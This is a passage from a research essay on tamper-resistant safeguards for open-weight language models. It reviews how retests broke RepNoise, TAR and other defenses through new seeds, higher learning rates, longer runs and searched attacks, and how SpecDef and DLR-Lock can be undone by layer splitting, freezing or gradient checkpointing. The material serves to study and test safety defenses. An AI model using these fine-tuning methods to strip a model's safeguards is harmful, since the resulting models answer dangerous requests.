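Neither TAR nor PATCHER covers every attack an attacker might choose, and no list of simulated attacks could. But a defender who moves first does not always lose, since some published ciphers have withstood attacks chosen after their release.

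Kerckhoffs's principle dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that only a cipher's key should have to stay secret. The US government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001 after a public competition, and its design is fully public. Its shortest keys have 128 bits. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years to search half of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

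The designers of AES relied on the belief that no attack is much faster than trying every key, rather than preparing separately for each possible attack. Nobody has proved this, but people believe it because many skilled researchers have tried to break the cipher and failed. For some other systems, cryptographers can prove that any fast attack would provide a fast way to solve a famous mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. Such a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the problem really is hard.

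The coverage premise is therefore ambiguous. Covering every attack could mean preparing for each one separately, which no defender can do, or having one good reason to expect every attack to require a lot of computation, which cipher designers regularly have.

Ciphers also give the defender an enormous advantage. One more bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the user. In 1998, a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key for an older American standard in under three days, and the remedy was a longer key. Simulated attacks offer no comparable advantage. TAR used 48,000 simulated steps to build a defense that gave consistent results against attacks of 500 steps, and PATCHER gained little from simulations longer than 300 steps. A developer can spend more than an attacker because it pays once and has a larger budget, but this is a much weaker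 advantage than doubling the attacker's work with every bit.

A defense for open-weight models would have to rest on a hard computational problem, as a cipher does. The developer would need an argument that anyone who could recover a harmful and capable model for less than B could also solve that problem quickly. Publishing the weights doesn't rule this out in principle. A public number can have two secret prime factors that nobody can find in practice, and knowledge in public weights might likewise be hard to extract.

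However, an open-weight model has no key that its users hold and attackers lack. A developer could create one by putting the dangerous knowledge in a separate block of weights and encrypting it so that only approved users could unlock it. Someone without the key would have roughly a filtered model, and could try to teach it the missing knowledge. Even a perfect cipher might do nothing to slow that training.

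Attackers can also get around a hard problem by using their own data or by distilling the model. They never need to spend more than distillation costs, so a defense can't match the enormous security margins of cryptography, but it doesn't need to match them to be durable.

The known hardness of training doesn't show that fine-tuning attacks are hard. Finding the best weights is intractable in the worst case for some very small networks, but an attacker doesn't need the best weights or face the worst case, because the released model already works and ordinary training improves working models very reliably. To use the hardness of training as a defense, a developer would have to place a useful model where training is hard for everyone, and show that no easy change to the weights would return it to where training is easy. None of the four templates includes such an argument. They give developers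 a way to search for resistant weights, but no reason to believe that attacks left out of the search would be difficult.

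## How defenses fare when the attack changes

A defense's developers usually choose both the attacks it is trained against and the attacks used to test it. Other researchers have since attacked many of these defenses. Most of them made ordinary changes to the attacks, such as a new random seed, a higher learning rate or a longer run, and nearly every defense failed at least one of their tests.

### The same attack with a different seed

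In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise and TAR using the developers' published models. They chose these two defenses because both papers state clearly which attacks the defense should withstand, and they tested only fine-tuning attacks, which both papers cover.

RepNoise's developers fine-tuned their protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions with answers, and it still refused over 90% of new harmful questions. But their code always presented the training examples in the same order, so each attack had only one possible outcome. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. RepNoise's published results fell within the range of these runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost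 as harmful as the same attack made the ordinary Llama model.

TAR also did worse when it was retested. An early version of its paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the paper's test attacks, each 1,000 steps long, with five random seeds. Two of these attacks had originally been reported as complete failures, and the third as raising WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. In the repeated tests, all three raised accuracy above 60% with the best seed, close to the model's accuracy before TAR was applied.

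A defense that works most of the time gives little protection against an attacker who can try again. If it independently stops each run with 80% probability, the attacker needs five runs on average and has a 67% chance of at least one success in the first five (1 − 0.8⁵). At tens of dollars per run, five runs cost a few hundred dollars at most.

Qi, Wei and colleagues then made small changes to the attacks, replacing the developers' training code with a widely used program from Hugging Face while keeping the same settings. Attacks on both models became more reliable, and RepNoise became as vulnerable as the ordinary Llama model.

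They also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss jumped. They suspect that the oversized updates damaged the model, much as too high a learning rate ruins the one-weight model. When they made the first steps smaller, the jump largely disappeared and the attack restored most of the lost accuracy every time. Much of TAR's resistance may have come from an unstable start, which an attacker can avoid without special skill.

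Changing the fine-tuning data also weakened the defenses. Training RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples made it answer many harmful questions again. Training TAR on the text its developers had used to preserve its general ability restored much of its WMDP-Bio accuracy. The RepNoise result is clearer evidence that the safeguard had hidden an ability rather than removed it, because TAR's developers found dangerous material in the first version of their text, so some of TAR's gain may have been new learning.

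One version of TAR failed without any attack on its weights. It scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers find the answer in the full reply, it scored above 45%. A later version didn't have this weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

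The choice of test attacks also made TAR look stronger. The early paper averaged results over 28 attacks in biology, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the defense. Two successful attacks have little effect on an average of 28. For example, if those two reached 60% accuracy and the other 26 stayed at 30%, the average would be about 32%.

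### A higher learning rate

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked nine published models with trained-in safeguards, mostly unlearned models, at five learning rates. All nine were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. The researchers used the same attack as on the filtered model, training on WMDP-Bio questions for at most 510 steps. A run stopped early if accuracy on held-out questions passed 60% or the model's perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a doubling means the attack has damaged the model.

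The table shows the average number of steps needed to reach 60% accuracy over three runs. It covers six of the nine models and an undefended one, at four of the five rates. Where no run reached 60%, it shows the average accuracy after 510 steps instead.

| Model | Accuracy at start | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
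| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the two highest rates, no defense in the table lasted more than 70 steps on average. In a test at only the lowest rate, several of these defenses would seem to work, and TAR would seem to work extremely well. Chance also affects the results, since the averages of 223 and 300 have such wide spreads that each probably includes one run that lasted all 510 steps.

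Searching for a learning rate that works takes the attacker very little compute. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found that below the lowest of the five rates, models didn't reach the threshold within 510 steps, and above the highest they became unstable, so the useful rates span only a factor of about 30. An attacker who ran all five rates against TAR side by side would typically need about 330 steps in total.

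At its fastest, TAR took about 66 steps to reach 60%, compared with 10 for the undefended model. TAR was therefore six to seven times as slow, but this ratio is rough because the undefended model started much closer to 60% and the step counts come in multiples of ten. RMU was only about twice as slow as the undefended model.

The same researchers also fine-tuned models on harmful requests from BeaverTails. At the lowest rate, the RepNoise model gave harmful answers only about 10% of the time after nearly 2,600 steps. At the highest rate, it passed 60% after 63 steps, compared with 46 steps for TAR and 40 for an undefended Llama 3.1 model. These figures are less precise because each measurement used only 64 questions and a small classifier that sometimes mistakes garbled text for harmful text.

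### Training for longer

An attacker can also keep the same settings and train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues borrowed a test for this from research on image classifiers, where standard advice is to check that doubling the length of an attack doesn't make it more successful. The reasoning is that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

The experiment covered six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD), each applied to four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Each defended model was then fine-tuned with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, for three passes through the data (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates. This made 72 runs on defended models, plus 12 on undefended ones for comparison.

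The researchers measured harmfulness at 21 points in each run, using the average StrongREJECT score (from 0 to 1) on 1,000 new harmful requests. They measured general ability as average accuracy on four standard tests, using 600 questions in total.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. At the highest rate on Llama-3.1, the undefended model ended at 0.528 and the six defended ones ended between 0.515 and 0.527, so after three passes over the data, the defenses had made almost no difference to how harmful the model became. In one run on Llama-2, the Vaccine model's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 with no loss of general ability, which rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

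A score higher than at release doesn't necessarily mean the attack succeeded, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, which never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. VAA trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, focusing more on the safety examples it currently handles worst. It may have worked on Zephyr partly because it had already weakened the model, making it less useful to honest users too. General ability was 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for undefended Zephyr, and fell to 37.8% after the attack at the highest learning rate.

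In other runs, the attack itself damaged the model's general ability. VAA on Qwen3 reached a harmfulness of 0.363 at the highest rate, then fell back to 0.241, and over the whole run general ability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, close to guessing. An attacker who wanted a capable model would have gained little by the end, so the defender partly succeeded. CTRAP on Zephyr is harder to judge. Its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. CTRAP is supposed to ruin a model that is attacked this way, but this one kept about 87% of its measured ability.

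In most of the defended runs in *A Few Steps Further*, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Many of these defenses therefore delayed the attack very little.

The exact numbers are uncertain because each run used a single seed and Zloczower and colleagues built the defenses themselves. A defense's own developers might have produced a stronger version. The developers of SAM-unlearning, for example, had used it to remove biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to refusals. On the other hand, they deliberately used one plain attack and did not tailor it to any defense, so a real attacker could do better.

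### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* adds a search for better attacks. It covers nine threats and 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In two of the threats, someone accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by training it on harmless data. Six use harmful data: ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, LoRA, fine-tuning in other languages, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with tricks from jailbreak prompts. The last threat alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights.

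For each pair of model and threat, the researchers used a search program to try 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. They kept the combination that gave the highest StrongREJECT score without reducing accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, by more than 10% of its starting value.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack within this limit raised harmfulness above 0.74. One kind of jailbreak-tuning, which sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse, was the most effective attack on 14 of them. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller search that used only 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness of 0.93, while LoRA attacks had brought the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

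Only two of the five published defenses made a notable difference. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, reduced accidental damage. After training on harmless data, the CRL model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. CRL had no measurable effect against deliberate attacks, after which both models averaged 0.85. TAR lowered harmfulness under the worst attack by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

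The researchers also built seven defenses themselves on each of three models. TAR again did best, lowering average harmfulness after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine had the worst tradeoff, cutting the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10% while attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

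Some of these defenses do better against the weaker attacks their developers had in mind. The researchers limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful, then tuned Booster and a version of TAR against it. Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for both defenses on every model. A company that offers hosted fine-tuning and can restrict both the data and the number of steps might therefore benefit from a defense that fails once the weights are public.

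### How to count lost capability

*TamperBench* excludes attacks that wreck the model by setting a 10% limit on the loss of general ability. Without this limit, the search made Qwen3-8B look very harmful while cutting its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary. The CTRAP run on Zephyr lost about 13% of the model's general ability, so it would count as a failed attack under a similar limit, even though most attackers would be satisfied with the result.

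The limit is also relative to the defended model, so it doesn't account for anything the defense destroyed before release. The TAR model scored 18% before any attack, so an attacker may gain little by breaking it, but it was also a poor model to release.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tried to capture both sides in one number. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps, tested them every 100 steps, and calculated

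score = (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × general accuracy

averaged over the attack. By this measure, TAR came last, with 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training, scored 0.321. But the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316, and with only 100 questions per test, that difference could easily be noise. The highest score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, to which nobody had added a special defense against tampering.

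Multiplying a defense's score by the model's general ability after an attack favors models that stay capable. That makes sense for honest users who want to customize the model, but an attacker benefits from the same capability. A self-destructing defense, which is meant to ruin the model when someone attacks it, would score very low if it worked perfectly. It is better to report general ability before and after the attack separately. The first figure shows how much ability honest users lose to the defense, and the second shows how much the attacker gets.

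TAR's result also shows how a safety score can mislead. Its average on the first factor was 0.917, so it got only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions right. Random guessing would get 25%. The TAR model must often have failed to give a valid answer, which isn't evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

### From thousands of steps to dozens

Casper and colleagues contrast developers' claims of resistance to thousands of steps or more with independent results of several hundred, but these tests suggest the gap is wider. RepNoise's developers reported resistance to 10,000 harmful examples, but its safeguards failed in the BeaverTails attack after 63 steps of six examples each, or about 380 examples. TAR was claimed to resist 5,000 steps but failed after about 66, and the filtered models were claimed to resist 10,000 but failed after about 126.

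Only part of this gap is due to weaknesses in the defenses. The fast attacks on TAR and the filtered models used training questions much like those in the test, while the developers' attacks mostly used longer texts. Durability depends on how a defense performs against the best attack. Independent testers look for that attack, while developers report typical results from a fixed set, so some of the gap would also appear even if everyone had measured carefully.

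TAR's gap looks even larger when measured in examples rather than steps. One of the attacks that Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated used 64 passages per step, or 64,000 passages over 1,000 steps. The fast attack used about 400 questions.

Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which attacks their defense covers, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough. A comparable rating for a language model would have to specify the kinds of training and the attacker's budget, and someone would have to search hard for attacks that succeed within those limits.

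### What a record of broken defenses can prove

One successful attack is enough to refute a specific claim, such as that TAR resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. It can't show that durable defense is impossible. In the notation of the two-move game, that would require

for every θ in Θ, there is an A in 𝔄 with C(θ; A) ≤ B

Each successful retest finds an attack that works against one model. No number of retests will cover every useful model that anyone could release.

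The failures can still support an induction. Of the fifteen defenses that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed, ten have now failed at least one independent test. One of these, SEAM, failed when Kuo and colleagues attacked it without any fine-tuning. A simple way to turn such a record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, and all n defenses tested have failed, the probability that the next one fails is

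(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For ten failures, this gives 11/12, or about 92%. But the rule assumes the defenses are independent, and these share four templates, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in others built the same way. If each template counts as a single failure, the probability is 5/6, or about 83%. Both figures are rough, and they apply only to further defenses of the same general kind, not to one that works on a different principle.

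The record is also biased, both against and in favor of the defenses. Researchers mostly retest methods with public code or models, on models small enough for a university's budget, and a broken defense makes a more interesting paper than one that held. But most of the attacks were standard fine-tuning with modest searches, so attackers who studied one defense closely would probably need less effort to break it than these tests suggest.

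None of these retests included the other five defenses in the survey, so the retests don't show whether those defenses would survive. Antibody trains the model to keep refusing after one simulated harmful step. LoX strengthens the change that safety training has already made to the weights. AntiDote trains the model against harmful LoRA weights that a second network generates, and KT-IPA combines changes to internal activations with simulated attacks. The fifth is MLAC, a 2023 method from Henderson and colleagues, and TAR's developers had already found its approach inadequate on a large model. The retests also left out PATCHER and ART, although their own developers found attacks that often succeed against them. Even VAA on Zephyr has resisted only one attack recipe, at three learning rates.

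Research on adversarial examples has a similar history. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers published many defenses, and others broke them with small changes to the attack. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. TAR's exploding gradients are a close parallel. Qi, Wei and colleagues note that defenses against adversarial examples still regularly fail this way.

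Yet some approaches lasted. Training on strong adversarial examples gives image classifiers partial protection that has held up under years of attacks. Other methods come with a proof that no alteration to an image below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. The early failures therefore did not mean that every defense was worthless, although the surviving protection is limited and usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

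Those proofs depend on a limit to how much the attacker may change the image. An attacker who has a model's weights faces no such limit and can change them as much as their budget allows. A comparable proof for open-weight models would have to show the most an attacker could achieve with a given budget, whatever data, optimizer or schedule they choose. None of the defenses in these retests came with such a proof.

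## Making fine-tuning slow by design

The record of broken defenses is only weak evidence for the fourth premise, that no change to the weights can keep a model useful and make every attack require a lot of compute. Two other designs test this premise more directly because each is based on a general reason why training should be hard. SpecDef, by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, alters the weights so that training is stable only with tiny steps. DLR-Lock, by Sakamoto and colleagues, replaces parts of the model with networks that take little compute to run but a lot to train.

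### Why steep directions force small steps

In the one-weight model with the loss ½(a − 1)², training fails at any learning rate η above 2. If the loss is ½h(a − 1)² instead, each gradient step multiplies a − 1 by 1 − ηh, so training fails at any rate above 2/h. Here h is the curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weight changes.

High curvature is no obstacle if the model has only one weight, because a rate of 1/h reaches the minimum in a single step however large h is. It becomes an obstacle when steep and gentle directions occur together, as in this loss with two weights:

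L(u, v) = ½ · 10,000u² + ½(v − 1)²

Suppose the developer releases the model at u = 0.001 and v = 0. The attacker mainly needs to move v, which would take 11 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. But at that rate, the first step moves u from 0.001 to about −1 and raises the loss from about 0.5 to about 5,000. Only rates below 0.0002 are stable, and at 0.0001 the loss takes 11,513 steps to fall below 0.05.

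When the developer slowed training by replacing a with b/10, the attacker could raise the learning rate. The steep direction now prevents this. The attacker can still hold u fixed and train only v, which takes 12 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. In a real model, though, it may be much harder to tell which directions to hold fixed.

For a model with many weights, the curvatures form a matrix called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. The Hessian's largest singular value is the size of the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

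Rosati, Zeng and colleagues consider three ways to slow training: trapping the model at a bad minimum of the loss, moving its weights far from any good solution, and raising the curvature of the loss. They reject trapping the model because bad minima are rare and hard to find, and a little random noise lets training escape them. They reject moving the weights because a pre-trained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks, which leaves raising the curvature as the remaining option.

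A developer can raise the curvature through the weight matrices. Consider a chain of three weights with output c·b·a·x. If a grows by one unit, the output's sensitivity to c grows by b·x, so making b ten times as large makes this part of the curvature ten times as large. For a network of matrices, the researchers prove a bound of the form

σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

where σ₁(H) is the largest singular value of the Hessian and σ₁(B) that of a chosen weight matrix. A and C describe the surrounding layers and the data. The two cosines measure how well the directions that B stretches line up with the directions that A and C act on. If they don't line up at all, the bound is zero, and stretching B guarantees nothing.

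### SpecDef

SpecDef (short for spectral deformation) multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a factor α, then inserts a second matrix that shrinks the same directions by α. With α = 10,000, for example, a direction that the original matrix stretched by 3 is now stretched by 30,000 and then shrunk by 10,000. The two matrices together give the same outputs as the original, apart from rounding. The procedure involves no training and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.

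In most of the experiments, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues inflated 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even at α = 1 billion, the model's scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point. To test resistance, they took a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with an unlearning method called ELM and fine-tuned it on WMDP-Bio questions. They stopped each run when accuracy passed 60% or perplexity doubled, as in their attacks on other defenses. The table shows averages over three runs.

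| Inflation α | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% after 120 steps | 66% after 26 | 65% after 33 |
| 1,000 | 42% after 176 | 24% after 16 | 22% after 10 |
| 10,000 | 20% after 13 | 22% after 10 | 19% after 10 |

At α = 10,000, every run ruined the model within a couple of dozen steps, so SpecDef acts more like a self-destructing defense than a slow one, at least at these learning rates. An attacker would need a smaller rate to avoid the collapse, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing below about 10⁻⁶ because the updates are too small to have any numerical effect. The defense is meant to leave no usable rate between those that ruin the model and those that do nothing. This sweep did not test rates below 10⁻⁶, so the evidence that they do nothing comes from other models.

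Too little inflation can speed up an attack. In LoRA attacks on gpt-oss-20b at the lowest learning rate tested, the unaltered model took 580 steps to reach 61% accuracy. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 16 steps at an average accuracy of 67%, although at least one of the three ruined the model. Steep directions produce large gradients, which speed up the attack if the harmful task can be learned along those directions. At α = 10,000, all the runs ruined the model.

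The amount of inflation needed also depends on the attack. Setting α = 10,000 did not reliably stop fine-tuning on harmful requests from BeaverTails, and at the lowest learning rate the runs still ended at an average harmfulness of 62%. With α = 1 million, every run at every rate ruined the model. An attacker could also try optimizers that estimate curvature and adjust their steps to it. Muon, the best of the three tested, trained faster at α = 1,000 than on the unaltered model, but it failed in every run at α = 100,000.

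SpecDef also appeared to work on the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a version with nudity removed, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised the number of nude details in a set of test images from 59 to 311. With SpecDef, the number after the attack was zero. A drop below the original 59 suggests that the attack damaged the generator, which counts as a success for the defense under the researchers' rules.

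### What "provable" means here

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues describe SpecDef as provably slowing training when nobody is trying to get around it. They base this on two standard results about gradient methods. Let K be an upper limit on the curvature, D the distance from the released weights to the solution, and ε the target. For a smooth loss, plain gradient descent finds a point where the slope is at most ε within

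(K · D)² / ε²

steps. For a loss that is also bowl-shaped, a faster method due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov gets within ε of the minimum after

√(2K · D² / ε) − 1

steps. Both numbers grow with K, and the paper presents them as lower bounds on the length of an attack. But the derivations in its appendix start from the least progress that each step is sure to make, then calculate when that progress adds up to the target. They give numbers of steps that suffice. Training may need far fewer.

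The one-weight model with loss ½ · 1,000,000(a − 1)², starting at a = 0, is a counterexample to the stronger reading. With ε = 0.05, Nesterov's formula gives about 6,324 steps, but plain gradient descent with a learning rate of one millionth reaches the minimum in one step.

Nesterov's method is optimal in that, for some losses with curvature K, the number of steps needed by any method that uses only gradients grows in the same way. A particular language model's harmful loss may not be one of those losses. The theory proves that SpecDef preserves the outputs and can push the curvature above a chosen level when the directions line up. High curvature is also a good reason to expect plain gradient descent to become unstable. But no theorem here gives a minimum number of steps for an attack, even a naive one.

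Rosati, Carbo and colleagues later made the same distinction about their own work. Showing that each step of an attack makes at least some progress gives a bound on how quickly the attacker can recover a capability. A certificate of resistance, which SpecDef lacks, would have to show that no permitted attack can make more than a certain amount of progress.

The standard results are more useful to an attacker than to a defender. Their formulas directly imply that an attacker who can lower the curvature without changing the model's outputs can fine-tune the model in fewer steps.

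### The k-th-root attack

The paper's limit theorem gives an attacker a way to do this. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues first prove that a developer who wants to raise curvature without limit while preserving the outputs must do so through the weight matrices. The proof assumes the input data are bounded and the functions between the matrices neither amplify their inputs much nor bend too sharply. It covers simple feed-forward networks, and the researchers extend it to common architectures under further technical conditions.

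Now let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with n layers. The theorem states that an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) · n linear layers. The attacker splits each matrix into k matrices and divides the stretching among them, so the network grows to about k times its size but computes the same outputs. For M = 1,000,000, splitting each matrix in two leaves a largest singular value of 1,000. With k = 3, it falls to 100, because three successive stretches by 100 make a stretch by a million.

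The attacker doesn't need to bring the value down to 1, only to a level m at which training works. That takes

k = log M / log m

If training works at m = 100, an inflation of a million requires k = 3, and an inflation of a trillion requires k = 6, so squaring the inflation only doubles the size of the attacker's model. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the attacker's work, but here the developer has to increase the inflation by another factor of 100 just to add one more copy's worth of layers to the attacker's model.

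The researchers tested the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with a single layer inflated by 10⁵, 10⁶ or 10⁹, and with zero to three added layers in each case. Accuracy always passed 60% within 30 to 130 steps when the splitting left a factor of about 316 or less, while the unaltered model took 80 steps. Training always ruined the model when the remaining factor was 1,000 or more. At an inflation of 10⁶, the attack failed with k = 2 and succeeded with k = 3, as in the worked example.

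Undoing the defense takes more parameters when the developer has inflated every layer, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply. The researchers tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model whose refusals normally disappear within ten fine-tuning steps. SpecDef's extra matrices had already enlarged it from 360 million to 876 million parameters. They reported that undoing the defense then took about 4 times as many parameters at α = 100,000, 6 times at 1 million and 10 times at 10 million.

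The largest of these figures is doubtful because the attacked model had 4.99 billion parameters, only 5.7 times 876 million. Memory use also rose 5.7-fold, from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes. Each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. If the restored model still loses its refusals within ten steps, the attack takes a little over a minute.

An attacker may need even fewer resources than this, because the theorem only gives an amount of extra size that is enough. SpecDef can also be undone more easily. It inserts a compensating matrix next to the one it changes, so an attacker can multiply the two together to recover the original. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't try to hide the change because the k-th-root attack would work against a hidden version too. They did find that some crude attempts to undo the defense, such as scaling down the weights or storing them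 with less precision, destroyed the model.

If the developer has changed only a few layers, an attacker could also get around the defense by freezing the altered matrices. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues point out that a function-preserving change to frozen weights does not affect the gradients of the other weights, provided the loss still depends on those other weights in the same way. Each of SpecDef's pairs multiplies out to the original matrix, so this applies to any pair the attacker freezes. Training the rest of the network should then be as fast as before, apart from rounding errors.

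The limit theorem is strong evidence for the fourth premise in the case of curvature. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also argue that any method that tries to make harmful training converge slowly is open to the same attack, since they have ruled out traps and distance. This broader claim is less well supported, because their list of three options comes from formulas for how many training steps suffice, and a quantity missing from those formulas might still slow training in practice. A developer could also make each step take more computation without changing the number of steps.

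### Can a developer search for weights that resist training?

Sakamoto and colleagues agree that simple function-preserving changes are too easy to reverse. If a developer inserts an invertible matrix between two linear layers and cancels it with its inverse, an attacker can multiply the layers together and split the product evenly according to its singular values, which gives the same result whatever matrix the developer inserted.

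To avoid this, a developer could train the resistance into the weights, so that no simple formula removes it. The researchers call this self-defeating because the developer has to use optimization to find weights that are hard to train further, and the search gets harder as the weights do. The attacker also has access to the same gradients.

One test of the idea used a two-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each run trained the network to preserve its outputs while increasing either its distance from the original weights or its total curvature. The runs covered 29 settings for the balance between these goals at each of three learning rates. None reached a large distance or high curvature while keeping the original function. Such weights exist, because scaling one layer up and the other down produces them immediately, but gradient descent never reached them.

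The experiment supports the argument only for a very small network and two rough proxies for the difficulty of fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that neither proxy measures that difficulty, but they doubt that the full problem would be easier. TAR's training is evidence that such searches can achieve something, since it found weights that took six or seven times as many steps to attack as the undefended model's.

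The argument also doesn't apply to resistance that a developer can build without searching for it. Creating a hard problem doesn't always require solving one. For example, you can create a factoring problem by multiplying two secret primes, without factoring anything yourself. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore look for an operation that is naturally easier for people who run a model than for people who train it.

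### DLR-Lock

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A program that only runs the model can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them. Training also requires computing gradients, which means working backward from the output and using those values again, so the program must either store them all or recompute them.

Sakamoto and colleagues exploit this difference in DLR-Lock. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately through a few wide matrices. DLR-Lock replaces each of these blocks with a chain of roughly 140 thin layers that has about the same number of parameters. A thin layer computes

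hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + cᵢ Uᵢ s(Vᵢ norm(hᵢ))

Here h is a list of d numbers that represents a token, and norm rescales it to a standard size. V compresses the list to r numbers, s is a simple nonlinear function, U expands the result back to d numbers, and c is a trained scaling factor. DLR stands for deep low-rank residual, where the rank is r.

The developer first trains each chain separately to imitate the block it replaces. Small errors build up when the chains run together, so the developer then trains them jointly to match the original model's output probabilities. Joint training has the same memory problem as an attack, but the developer has to do it only once.

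The expected gain in memory follows from counting parameters. If the original block has internal width m, its three matrices have 3dm parameters. A thin layer has about 2dr, so the same budget pays for 3m/(2r) layers. Each stores on the order of d numbers per token during training, and the whole chain stores about

d · 3m/(2r) = 1.5m · (d/r)

The original block stores on the order of m numbers, so memory use grows in proportion to d/r. For the smallest model in the experiments, d is 1,024 and r is 32, so d/r is 32. Halving r would double both the depth and the ratio.

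The researchers turn this into a bound on the locking factor, κ. For every task and every target performance p, a lock with factor κ must satisfy

C(locked model → p) ≥ κ · C(original model → p)

C is the fewest processor-hours an attacker needs to reach p by any method. The lock must also preserve the model's quality within a set tolerance. The researchers prove that κ grows at least in proportion to d/r, but only for an attacker who keeps every intermediate number in memory. The proof also assumes that both models need the same amount of training text, that the feed-forward blocks use most of the memory, and that a processor's speed is proportional to the number of tokens that fit in its memory at once.

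Attackers can avoid the first condition with gradient checkpointing, a standard option in training software that stores only some of the intermediate numbers and recomputes the rest. Its basic form adds about a third to the computation. The factor of 32 therefore describes one inefficient attack and doesn't establish a locking factor of 32 under the definition.

### How much DLR-Lock slows training

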